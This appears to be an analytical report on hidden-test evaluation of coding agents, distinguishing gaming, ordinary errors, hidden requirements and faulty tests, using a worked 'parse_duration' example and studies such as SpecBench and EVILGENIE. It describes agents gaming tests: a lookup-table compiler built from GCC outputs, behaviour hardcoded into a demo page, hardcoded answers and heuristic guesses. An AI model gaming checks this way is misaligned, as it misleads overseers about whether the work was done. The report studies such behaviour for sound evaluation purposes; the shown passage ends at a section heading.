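# Complete specifications and hidden tests in fair evaluations of code-writing systems

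## Specifications, tests and what a failed test can mean

Hidden-test evaluation is the usual way to measure how well an automated system writes software. An evaluator gives the system a written task, and the system produces a program. A grading program, or *grader*, then runs the submission on inputs the system has not seen and compares the results with the expected ones. The systems are now mostly coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands until they submit their work. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) sort the benchmarks into two families, one of short self-contained problems and one of changes to real software projects, both of which rely on hidden tests.

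The resulting score is harder to interpret than to compute, because a program can fail a hidden test when the program is wrong, when the specification omits what the test checks, or when the test is mistaken. We need a few terms to tell these cases apart, and a small example to apply them to.

### The parts of an evaluation

The *specification* is everything that the evaluator tells the system, or that the system can find in the material it receives, about what the program must do. When the task is to change an existing project, this includes the surrounding code as well as the task text. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of one such benchmark, the investigating agents had access to each project's files because a request that looks ambiguous on its own often becomes clear from the neighbouring code and its conventions. A *frozen specification* is one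 whose exact text the evaluator fixes before the graded runs and keeps the same for every system.

Suppose the task text is this:

> Write a function `parse_duration` that takes a duration such as "1h30m" and returns the total in seconds (5400 in this example). The units h, m and s may each appear at most once, in that order.

There is nothing in it about "1.5h".

A *test vector* is a test input and the result the grader expects for it, for example "2h" with 7200. *Visible tests* are those the system can read or run while it works. Here they are "1h30m" with 5400, "45s" with 45, and "2h" with 7200. *Hidden tests* are those the evaluator uses for grading and the system never sees. They usually come with a *reference solution*, a program that the benchmark's makers treat as correct, often the original developers' own. A convenient way to produce test vectors is to run the reference solution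 on some inputs and record the outputs.

The following program passes all three visible tests:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    answers = {"1h30m": 5400, "45s": 45, "2h": 7200}
    return answers[text]
```

It has no code for handling hours, minutes or seconds, and it crashes on "3h". This is *gaming*, which means making the checks pass without doing what the specification requires. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this variety "visible-test overfitting" and lists signs of it in the code, such as branches that depend on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files.

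Real systems do this on large tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 such tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel, each with a specification, a visible test suite and a hidden one. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it submitted looks up its input in the table and emits code that prints the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

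### Four explanations of a failure

Three hidden tests and two more programs extend the example. The careful parser reads whole numbers followed by units and meets every requirement in the text. The hasty parser is a sincere attempt, but it mistakenly treats whatever follows the hours as minutes. Both pass the three visible tests.

| Hidden input | Grader expects | Text requires | Careful parser | Hasty parser | Lookup table |
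|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2h5s" | 7205 | 7205 | 7205 | 7500 | crash |
| "1.5h" | 5400 | left open | error message | error message | crash |
| "10m" | 10 | 600 | 600 | 600 | crash |

On "2h5s" the hasty parser makes an *ordinary error*, meaning a failure by a system that tried to meet a stated requirement and got it wrong. The specification has no example with hours and seconds but no minutes, yet its rule plainly covers that case. The lookup table fails the same test, but the cause is gaming. The test is a *fair test*, meaning one that accepts every result the specification permits for its input. For "2h5s" the only permitted result is 7205.

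The specification does not settle how to handle the input "1.5h". Perhaps the reference solution happened to read numbers with a routine that accepts decimals, and the evaluator recorded its output, 5400, as the expected answer. A programmer who has only the specification could just as well reject the input. The grader therefore imposes a *hidden requirement*, behaviour that it requires but that the specification neither states nor implies. The matching defect in the specification is *under-specification*: the specification permits several behaviours, but the grader accepts only some of them. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from CooperBench, a benchmark in which two agents add interacting features to one project. One task text asked for support for JSON and CSV files, but the hidden tests also required support for YAML.

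With "10m", the fault is in the test. The text specifies seconds but the expected result is in minutes, perhaps left over from an earlier draft of the task, so a correct program must fail. A test that contradicts the text is a *faulty test*. Du and colleagues found a real example in CooperBench, where a task named a parameter `compress` but the tests used `compression`, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly could not pass.

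OpenAI separates overly strict tests, which enforce implementation details absent from the task text, from underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Both count as hidden requirements in this report, because in either case the system lacks information it needs to pass the tests. A broken test environment can also make a correct program fail, but evaluators can catch that fairly easily by checking that the reference solution still passes. The same check can't catch the hidden requirement in "1.5h", because that requirement came from the reference solution.

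### Why the explanation matters

The grader reports only that a test failed. That may be enough for a contestant in a programming competition, but an evaluator usually wants to draw a conclusion about the system, and that conclusion depends on why the test failed.

An estimate of what a system can do should count its ordinary errors but not failures caused by hidden requirements or faulty tests, which lower the score by an amount that depends on how the benchmark was built. This matters when developers use scores to decide what is safe to release. OpenAI uses coding results in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concluded that SWE-bench, then a leading benchmark of repairs to real projects, systematically underestimated what models could do. In a safety assessment, underestimating is worse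 than overestimating, because it makes a model look less able to work on its own than it is.

Gaming also distorts the estimate of an agent's ability, though less obviously. The lookup-table compiler scored zero on the hidden tests, but that score understated the agent's ability to write a compiler. Zhao and colleagues found that an earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table because it selected whichever candidate did best on the visible tests.

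Evaluators also want to know whether the system did the work or gamed the tests. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible tests and call the difference the reward hacking gap. The compiler has a gap of 97 points. An SQL database program that passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 points, but the researchers describe that gap as not deliberate. The agent had written separate code for each kind of query operation, and the pieces failed when one query combined several of them. In this report's terms, that is closer to an ordinary error than to gaming. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that failures to make features work together were much more common, so a large gap is weak evidence of misconduct until someone reads the code.

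Even that reading of the gap assumes that hidden tests add no requirements to the specification, and Zhao and colleagues say they designed theirs to add none. The assumption matters a lot, because without it a program can have a large gap and still meet the specification. In the table above, the careful parser does everything the specification requires and passes all three visible tests, but it passes only one of the three hidden tests, a gap of 67 points.

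The remedies also differ. If the failure is an ordinary error, the developers can improve the system. If it is gaming, they have reason to examine what their training rewards. In the "1.5h" and "10m" cases, the evaluator has to repair the task instead.

### Where hidden tests come from

Automatic grading is nearly as old as the teaching of programming. *Automatic graders for programming classes* (1960) describes a program at Rensselaer that graded twenty students' exercises in five minutes on an IBM 650. *An automatic grading scheme for simple programming exercises* describes a later university system that already had the two stages evaluators use today, in which students tested their programs on their own data before a final run on data the system supplied.

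Programming contests have developed rules for both the problem text and the tests. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) is a revised edition, still in use, of guidelines that Tom Verhoeff first wrote in 1988 for contests in the style of the ICPC, the international collegiate competition. Under these guidelines, authors specify each problem "completely and unambiguously", including the permitted range of every input value and output details such as trailing blanks and leading zeros. The judges prepare public sample data and secret test data. Several people write reference solutions independently, in at least two families of programming languages, and the problem's author at first keeps the intended method from the other judges so that their solutions stay independent. Someone also writes a program to check that the secret inputs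 obey the limits in the text. Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a file format in which organisers exchange problems, now has separate folders for sample and secret data, and only the secret folder is mandatory.

ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) guarantee that test cases respect the input format and bounds in the problem statement, and a team that suspects an ambiguity in the statement or an error in the test data may also ask the judges to look into it. The judges can decline if they find the statement clear enough. Still, the independent solvers have a chance to catch a hidden requirement before the contest, and the many contestants have an incentive to find any that remain.

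Conformance testing, by contrast, starts from a standard published before any testing begins. The US standards institute NIST runs a validation programme for implementations of cryptographic algorithms. Its server generates test cases, known as "test vectors", to match the capabilities of each implementation. Anyone may practise on a demonstration server, but certificates are available only through the production server, which is restricted to accredited laboratories. NIST also publishes sample vectors for informal checks, but warns that passing them does not replace validation. A vendor who fails can check the standard to see what the algorithm should have done. Validation of Ada compilers worked in a similar way, with a published language standard and a standard test suite, and the reports listed withdrawn tests separately from failed ones.

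The benchmarks that now matter most for coding agents instead draw their tasks from the histories of software projects. As OpenAI describes SWE-bench, each task starts from a resolved issue, meaning a user's bug report or request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue is linked to a pull request, the set of changes a developer made to resolve it. The issue text becomes the task text, the developer's code becomes the reference solution, and the tests in the pull request become the hidden tests. Some of these tests must fail before the change and pass after it. Others must pass both before and after, to show that the change broke nothing else.

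This is economical, and the tasks are real. But the people who wrote the tests were checking one particular change, whose code they could see, and were not setting a standard for every possible solution. OpenAI makes this point about pull-request tests in general. Gorinova and colleagues add that such tests carry over the original developer's decisions about which functions exist and what arguments they take. The people who filed the issues were starting a conversation with maintainers, not writing specifications, and part of what was finally agreed may appear only later in that conversation.

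An example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how a specification can omit details that a test requires. A user reported that the library ignored one function's `copy` option and asked whether he was overlooking something. The developers decided to retire the option. According to OpenAI, the test from their pull request requires a deprecation warning whenever someone uses the option, with exact wording that includes the version that deprecated the option and the version that will remove it. The developers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the evaluated agent cannot read. Later audits have found many more such cases in mined benchmarks.

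Some newer benchmarks start with the tests and add the specification afterwards. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, take developers' tests from project histories and have a language model write each specification from them, using commit messages and issue texts as aids. They acknowledge that an agent could then fail for reasons "that are not the agent's". Before release, they had models attempt every task from its specification alone, and they rewrote specifications that omitted behaviour the tests required. This method brings the specification closer to the tests but invites the *circularity objection*, the charge that the specification, the tests and the judgement of fairness come from one another, so their agreement shows nothing.

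## Why test inputs may be hidden

A system can fail a hidden test on an input that it was never shown. Whether that is unfair depends on what the evaluator withheld. Du and colleagues write that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". On their account, an evaluator may withhold test code, inputs, edge cases and the reference solution, as long as the public task text supports the behaviour that the tests check for.

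A hidden test may use new inputs as long as the specification covers them. If the specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON, the evaluator may test the program on a JSON file that the system has never seen. Testing for YAML support that the specification never mentions would add a new requirement. Similarly, a specification that asks for an error log does not justify a grader that accepts only one exact, unpublished message.

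### Fair and discriminating tests

For each input x, let S(x) be the set of results that the specification permits, and let A(x) be the set that the grader accepts. A result may be a value, an error or any other behaviour the grader can observe. A test is fair, as defined earlier, if S(x) is a subset of A(x). It is *discriminating* if A(x) is a subset of S(x), so that the grader accepts only permitted results. If a test is both fair and discriminating, the grader accepts exactly the permitted results.

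Here are the three hidden tests of `parse_duration` again, with a fourth that grades "2h5s" carelessly:

| Hidden input | S(x) | A(x) | Fair | Discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2h5s" | 7205 | 7205 | yes | yes |
| "1.5h" | 5400 or an error | 5400 | no | yes |
| "10m" | 600 | 10 | no | no |
| "2h5s", careless grader | 7205 | any positive number | yes | no |

The test on "1.5h" is unfair because the careful parser's error message is in S(x) but not in A(x). The careless test on "2h5s" never fails a correct program, but it also passes the hasty parser, which wrongly returns 7500.

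Researchers in conformance testing use similar terms for whole test suites. In *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*, Tretmans calls a suite *sound* if every correct implementation passes it, *exhaustive* if every implementation that passes it is correct, and *complete* if it is both sound and exhaustive.

A test suite is sound if and only if every test in it is fair, at least when the specification treats each input separately. If every test is fair, the grader accepts every result in S(x) for each test input x. A correct program returns one of these results, so it passes. If one test is unfair, the grader rejects a permitted result. A program that returns this result and behaves correctly on all other inputs, as the careful parser does, meets the specification but fails the suite.

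Exhaustiveness is much harder to achieve. The three visible tests of `parse_duration` are all fair and discriminating, yet the lookup table passes them. An exhaustive suite would need a discriminating test on every input for which the specification rules anything out. Tretmans notes that in almost all practical cases a complete suite would be infinitely large, so testers have to settle for soundness in practice. A program that fails a sound suite must be wrong, but a program that passes may be wrong too.

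Tretmans also gives a method for generating sound tests from a formal specification. At each step the tester stops, sends an input that the specification provides for, or checks the program's next output. The tester fails the program only if the specification does not allow that output. The verdicts come from the specification, so this method could not have produced the test on "1.5h", whose expected result came from running the reference solution.

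Most benchmarks have no formal specification to generate tests from, but their makers can approximate the method. In *CodeMidas* (2026), a system that turns existing code into programming tasks, an agent runs the reference solution to find expected values only for results that the task statement determines. For other results, the tests check only the stated constraints. If the statement requires an exception type but doesn't give the message, the tests enforce the type and accept any message. An agent then reviews every check for restrictions that the statement does not support, such as exact wording or incidental ordering, and replaces them with checks of behaviour. In the notation above, the review enlarges A(x) until it contains S(x).

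### The argument for hiding inputs

The case for hidden inputs rests on three premises:

1. A stated rule settles which results are permitted for every input it covers, including inputs that appear in no example.
2. The hidden tests use only inputs that the rule covers, and they accept every result that the rule permits.
3. A program that follows the rule returns a permitted result on each of these inputs.

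Such a program therefore passes tests on whichever inputs the evaluator chooses, and its author does not need to know those inputs in advance. For example, the text of `parse_duration` determines that "7h12m" is 25,920 seconds, even though no example mentions it. Premise 2 is the one that evaluators tend to violate. The "1.5h" test violates its first half because the rule does not cover fractions, and the "10m" test violates its second half because the grader rejects the permitted result.

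The argument protects correct programs, and a fallible programmer does lose something when the tests are hidden. Had the author of the hasty parser been able to run the test on "2h5s", the failure would have exposed the mistake. But the information needed to avoid the mistake was already in the specification. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can apply a stated rule without being corrected has good reason to withhold the correction. (An evaluator who wants to know how well a system works with a test suite at hand should supply one, and is then measuring something else.)

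Hiding test inputs also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are fair. Until someone with access audits the tests, outsiders have to rely on the evaluator's own review.

Hidden tests give the evaluator evidence about inputs that nobody tested. Suppose a program is wrong on a share p of all inputs and the evaluator draws n hidden inputs at random. If the tests are fair and discriminating, the program passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on 2% of inputs passes 20 tests with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and passes 150 tests with probability 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05. Passing 20 out of 20 tests is therefore rather weak evidence of a low error rate, since even a program that is wrong on 14% of inputs would do so with a probability of about 0.05.

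The calculation assumes that the program does not depend on which inputs the evaluator drew. The lookup table depends on them entirely, because its author wrote it from the three visible tests. It is certain to pass those tests but has almost no chance of passing on 20 new inputs. The inputs therefore need to stay unknown only until the program is final, and an evaluator can get the same protection by publishing the method of generating inputs and drawing new ones after submission. The protection is lost if the agent can read the hidden material. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this failure among others, and *SWE-bench Science* (2026) guards against it by loading its private tests into a separate container only after submission.

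Few evaluators draw their tests at random, and there are good reasons not to. A random sample of everyday durations might contain very few with hours and seconds but no minutes, the case where the hasty parser fails. The text allows seven combinations of units, from hours alone to all three together, and an evaluator who writes one test for each will catch the hasty parser with seven inputs. But (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't apply to chosen inputs, so passing them gives no error rate for inputs in general.

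### What happens when the tests are visible

A system may score higher when it can see the tests because it ran a test and corrected an ordinary error, because it gamed the test, or because it learned something from the test that the specification left out. Only in the last case does the higher score show that the version with hidden tests was unfair. Two experiments help to separate these explanations. In one, the systems could run the tests but not read them, and in the other, they could read the tests but not run them.

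Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran an evaluation of the first kind in *Building to the Test*. They gave GitHub's Copilot coding agent a working data table written in React, a framework for web interfaces, and asked for a reusable library with the same behaviour in Angular, another framework. The working table served as the specification, so the agent could check it to answer any question about behaviour. The original table passes all 222 of the grader's tests.

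The researchers ran each of two models (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run the tests and see the names of those that passed, but was instructed to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance. The source code of the tests stayed hidden throughout.

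The six runs without the tests scored between 148 and 189. Of the twelve runs with access, eleven used the tests and scored 221 or 222, and one never ran them and scored 161. Hidden requirements probably do not explain the lower scores, since the original table showed all the required behaviour. The agents had left behaviours missing or wrong, and their own unit tests did not cover the interactive features where the gaps were. The size of the difference is less certain because the researchers had to write an adapter to connect each of the six libraries to the tests, and the agents with test access could also view a rendered catalogue of the original components.

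Tests of an interface component need a page that displays it, so the suite ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the eleven runs, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into that page and left the matching part of the library unused or absent, a failure that the near-perfect scores did not reveal. One run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. To confirm the diagnosis, the researchers disabled the column-resizing code in two libraries whose runs had both scored 222. All 29 resizing tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of them failed in the Claude run, as they should when the page uses the library's code.

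The task text asked for reusable building blocks in every condition, so this behaviour fits the definition of gaming given earlier. Ma and colleagues prefer not to call it reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents could not read them. Every test was fair, but the suite was far from exhaustive because it did not check whether the library did the work. Agents that could run the suite worked towards what it covered. None of the six runs without access showed the problem. The experiment used one task with three repetitions per cell, and the researchers leave open how common the behaviour is.

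Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five fairly small models 148 hard Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They included none of each task's tests in the prompt, about half of them, or all of them. In two further conditions, they included the tests but forbade the model to use them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt.

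| Model | No tests | About half | All | All, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 41.2 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 29.7 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT5-nano | 24.4 | 39.5 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

The models wrote their programs without running anything, so the gain must have come from the content of the tests. Some of that content belonged in the task text. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model wrote a program that took an ordinary file path. The tests used addresses beginning with `file://`, and the models that saw the tests handled only such addresses. In another task, the models copied the exact error message that the tests required. For both tasks, S(x) contains results that the grader rejects, so the hidden tests were unfair, and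 the low score without them is partly due to the benchmark.

The doubled scores are therefore not a reliable measure of gaming. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its task texts, and they used the shorter of the benchmark's two versions of each text, which leaves out usage examples and parameter types. When they examined more than 30 tasks by hand, they found that models most often adjusted their programs to match the behaviour the tests implied. Models copied test content into their programs less often, and doing so sometimes caused errors. In one task, OpenCoder copied an empty data structure from a test, and its program then failed to raise an exception that the task required. The study does not measure how much each of these causes contributed to the gain. It does show that telling a model to ignore visible tests is no substitute for hiding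 them, because the instruction barely changed the scores.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) supports the same conclusion for larger tasks, in which agents build an entire software project from a written description. Showing the agents the full test suite raised their scores substantially, but only to below 60%. Since the agents then had all the information the tests could give, most of the remaining shortfall was presumably because they failed to build the project.

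Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of a milder form of visibility, in which models see only the tests for earlier requests and not those for the new behaviour. In their benchmark, a model makes the next change to a project in which either an agent or the human developers carried out the earlier requests. The first version left the earlier tests in the project, and the second hid them too. For the two models with clean runs in both versions, the visible tests raised scores by four to five percentage points. They did not detectably change the difference between agent-built and human-built projects, which the researchers wanted to measure.

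They give two reasons for the gain. The earlier tests helped the agent avoid breaking existing features, which is ordinary error correction. They also revealed names, function signatures and conventions that the next specification assumed. The second reason matters to evaluators because if a specification relies on a convention that an agent can find only in a test file, removing that file creates a hidden requirement.

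### Hard cases

An evaluator may make the hidden inputs much harder than the examples, provided the same stated rule covers them. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 72 tasks of this kind, in which an agent adds a mechanism to a video game. It divides the information into three layers. The written brief gives the required behaviour, the interface and the rules of the game, including the fact that the grader rebuilds the scene on every run. The brief omits the scored scenes and the code of the judge, the program that checks the game's state at every step of the simulation.

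In one task, the agent rebuilds the code that moves a character. The brief requires the character to climb steps up to a set height from any direction, and not to treat taller obstacles as steps. In the public example, the character approaches a single step from one side. In a scored scene, it approaches from the opposite side, and there is a wall too high to climb farther along its path. The agent has not seen this approach or the wall, but the brief covers both. If the brief had said only that the character must climb steps, the scene would be harder to justify, because an evaluator would have to argue that every reasonable reading includes all directions.

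The judge also varies how the rest of the game calls the agent's code, for example by making several calls at once. Handling simultaneous calls would be a hidden requirement if the brief and the visible interface allowed only one call at a time. Che and colleagues restrict the variations to what the visible interface and its rules for callers permit.

Che and colleagues also test their judge for fairness and discrimination. To check fairness, they require it to accept a correct solution and a second program that behaves the same but is built differently. To check discrimination, they require it to reject a naive solution and a series of mutants, each a correct program with one capability removed. When they compared judges built with and without the mutants, those built without them accepted some incorrect submissions. The fairness check is weaker, because two correct programs may happen to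 agree on a point that the brief leaves open.

The 72 tasks have 1,451 test cases, or about 20 each. By the earlier calculation, a program that is wrong on 2% of inputs would pass 20 random tests two times in three. The benchmark instead uses scenes that its makers designed to expose particular mistakes, and randomizes only the numbers within each scene. The best of 20 combinations of model and agent software still solved only 53% of the tasks. In about three quarters of the failed scenes, the submission ran but broke a required behaviour.

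The hidden tests of SpecBench consist largely of combinations of stated features. The input "2h5s" is a small example of a combination, since the visible tests show hours and seconds only separately. A combination is fair when the stated rules together determine its result, which they may not do even if each rule is clear alone. Suppose the specification of `parse_duration` also allowed a leading minus sign, so that "-2h" gives −7200, and offered an option to round the result up to a whole minute. The input "-1m30s" is −90 seconds, and rounding "up" could mean towards zero, giving −60, or towards a larger duration, giving −120. A hidden test that accepts only one of these results adds a requirement, even though the specification states both features.

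A specification may not say how a system should respond to inputs outside its stated domain. Tretmans discusses a candy machine whose specification says that it delivers liquorice after someone pushes the button, but does not mention a second push. The machine might then ignore the push, supply a candy or report an error, and Tretmans takes the omission to mean that the author does not care which. If a correct machine could never do anything the specification leaves out, no real machine would count as correct, because people can always push the button twice. Tretmans therefore compares the machine with the specification only after sequences of events that the specification describes.

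In the notation above, S(x) contains every possible result when x is outside the domain. A fair test on such an input must accept every result, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. The ICPC's guarantee about its test data avoids this problem.

The evaluator has other options for "1.5h". The specification requires the function to return the total in seconds, so one could argue that it rules out a plainly wrong number, such as the 18,000 that a parser would return if it read only the "5h". A test that accepts either 5400 or an error would then be fair, and it would fail a parser that made this mistake. Alternatively, the evaluator could add a sentence to the specification that requires an error for any text other than whole numbers followed by units. An error would then be the only permitted result for "1.5h", and the evaluator could include any number of malformed durations in the hidden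 tests.

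## Why a hidden requirement makes a failure ambiguous

A program can pass every visible test but fail a hidden one whether or not the system gamed the visible tests. The lookup table for `parse_duration` is a case of gaming. The hasty parser, however, fails on "2h5s" because of an ordinary error, and the careful parser fails on "1.5h" even though it contains no error.

### What the inference needs

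The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The grader works, so no program fails for technical reasons.
2. The hidden tests are fair, so no program fails for returning a result that the specification permits.
3. A system that tried to meet the specification would have succeeded.

An evaluator can repair a broken grader or an unfair test, although getting even the grader to work takes some effort. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs a benchmark whose original grader could not install its hidden tests if the agent had edited one of the same files. Two models lost 44 runs to this fault before the repair and none after it. But no repair to the benchmark can make premise 3 true, because that premise is about the code-writing system, and it is often false on difficult tasks.

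An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a system submits 1,000 programs, of which 100 game the visible tests, 300 contain an ordinary error, and 600 meet the written specification. Of the programs that game the visible tests, 90% pass those tests and fail a hidden one. Half of the programs with an ordinary error also pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one, while the rest either fail a visible test or contain a mistake that no test catches. If the hidden tests are fair, all the programs that meet the specification pass. Now suppose a hidden requirement makes 70% of the programs that meet the specification fail, and the other figures stay the same.

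| | All programs | Pattern with fair tests | Pattern with a hidden requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary error | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Meets the text | 600 | 0 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 660 |
| Probability of gaming | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.14 |

With fair tests, a program that shows the pattern is gamed with probability 90/240, or 0.375. With the hidden requirement, the probability is 90/660, or about 0.14, which is barely more than the 0.10 that the evaluator could have assumed before grading. (A real hidden requirement would probably catch more of the gamed and mistaken programs too. But even if all of them showed the pattern, the probability would be only 100/820, or 0.12.)

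Once the specification is complete, the 420 programs that met the original text no longer count as failures, so a missing requirement can't explain a failed hidden test. The 150 programs with ordinary errors remain, and they still outnumber the gamed ones. A failed hidden test then shows that the program is wrong, but in this example the cause is still more likely to be a mistake than gaming.

An evaluator who counted every program with the pattern as gamed would report a gaming rate of 24% with fair tests and 66% with the hidden requirement, although the true rate is 10%. The hidden requirement can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a weaker system also games 10% of its tasks, but makes an ordinary error in 80% and meets the text in only 10%. With fair tests, 49% of its programs show the pattern, against 24% for the stronger system. With the hidden requirement, the figures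 are 56% for the weaker system and 66% for the stronger one. The stronger system appears to game more because more of its programs meet the text.

### What the SpecBench gap measures

SpecBench measures this pattern with its reward hacking gap, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues argue that a program that meets the specification should pass both suites, so a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy".

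If the hidden tests are fair, a correct program passes both suites. Inferring gaming from a positive gap also requires premise 3, and it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own finding that deliberate exploits were rare. Each task has a reference solution that passes every test, but the "1.5h" test showed that this does not establish fairness.

The gap grows with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap is 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which increase in number much faster than the visible tests do.

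An agent can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones without any gaming. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets every feature right on its own, and that any two features work together with probability 0.9, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test that combines four features depends on six pairs, so the program passes it with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If the visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests each combine four, the agent would score 100% on the visible tests and about 53% on the hidden ones, and ordinary errors would account for the whole 47-point gap.

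Nearly all models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. Ordinary errors would produce this result, but so would gaming if weaker models game the tests more often because they cannot do the work.

In a case study that is easier to interpret, Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's compiler tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its development used the GCC torture suite and never SpecBench, so nobody could have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The researchers nevertheless present this gap as reward hacking, arguing that the agent had optimized for the torture suite.

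Almost all of the gap came from 61 hidden tests on invalid programs, such as one with a `break` outside a loop. The compiler accepted many programs it should have rejected, and nothing in the torture suite would have exposed this. The researchers regard rejecting such programs as a core part of the C language. The gap would be 14.5 points whether or not the task text includes this requirement. If it does, the failures are ordinary errors. Otherwise, about a fifth of the 299 hidden tests may impose a hidden requirement, because the visible tests cover features such as pointers and control flow.

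Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combinations of features to the visible tests while keeping the hidden tests the same. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could fix its mistakes once it saw them. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, and they suggest that those combinations are hard to implement.

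In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up 43 small routines for graphics processors, and the visible score was the speed of the routine on its own. The researchers labelled a result as reward hacking if the routine became faster but the training of a full model that used it did not, or if the full-model evaluation failed. By this rule, 73.8% of the results were reward hacking. But a genuine improvement to a routine may make no measurable difference to a program that spends little time running it. An agent could therefore improve the visible score by making the routine faster, as intended, and still receive the label.

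### Checking the pattern against human review

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared the pattern with what people found when they read the code. The researchers gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, to three agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

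Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Human reviewers classified seven of them as reward hacking. Three others were correct but too slow, and one missed an edge case. The remaining three were "heuristic" solutions, which solve part of the problem and guess the rest. One of these, by Claude Code, computed the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones, with a comment that the answer to most large test cases was probably 0.

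Half of these failures were therefore gaming, but the share depends heavily on the problems. In nine of the 154 problems, which the researchers call ambiguous, the tests reject some valid outputs or contradict the text. Five of the seven cases of gaming came from those nine problems. On the other 145, nine submissions showed the pattern: two were gaming, four were ordinary errors and three were heuristic solutions. Even if the heuristic solutions count as gaming, nearly half of these nine failures had an innocent explanation. The numbers are very small, but they come from real submissions and support the same conclusion as the invented example.

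The researchers also tested two other detection methods, a model judge and hidden tests. The judge received the problem text and the final code, but no tests. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the confirmed cases. Whenever it judged that a program with the pattern was legitimate, the human reviewers agreed. The hidden tests added little. They raised false alarms on the four ordinary errors and missed three heuristic programs that passed every test. They also give no information about programs that fail the visible tests, although Claude Code sometimes stored a few answers and still failed.

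The other method, which looked for changes to the test files, flagged six runs, all by Gemini, but none of them gained an undeserved pass. In five, the agent deleted the test script after passing every test, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the script but submitted a correct program.

The judge's record is limited evidence of how well it works. Human reviewers read only 27 submissions, and one of the methods had flagged nearly all of them, so a case that every method missed would not appear in the counts. The reviewers confirmed only twelve cases among the 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, and contest programs are short and easy to read.

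The ambiguous problems show another effect of an unstated requirement. One problem asks for any pair of numbers (A, M) that satisfies a condition depending on an input N. For N = 1, every pair with M = 1 is valid, but the grader accepts only (20250126, 1). A program would almost never return this pair unless it was hardcoded. Codex hardcoded test answers in four of the nine ambiguous problems and one of the other 145. Claude Code did so in three ambiguous problems and three others, and Gemini in two ambiguous problems and no others.

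Here the arbitrary requirement also appears in the visible tests, so a sincere program usually fails those tests already. All five programs that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden test were gamed. The requirement gave the agents a reason to store answers but, unlike in the invented example, did not make sincere programs look gamed.

A hidden requirement also makes gaming harder to define. Suppose a program solves the problem correctly but also includes a special case that returns (20250126, 1) for N = 1. The special case exists only to pass a test, but its result is valid. Gabor and colleagues count this as reward hacking but concede that one could reasonably call it benign. GPT-5 did worse as a judge on the ambiguous problems, with two false alarms and two misses.

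### Tasks that a sincere program cannot pass

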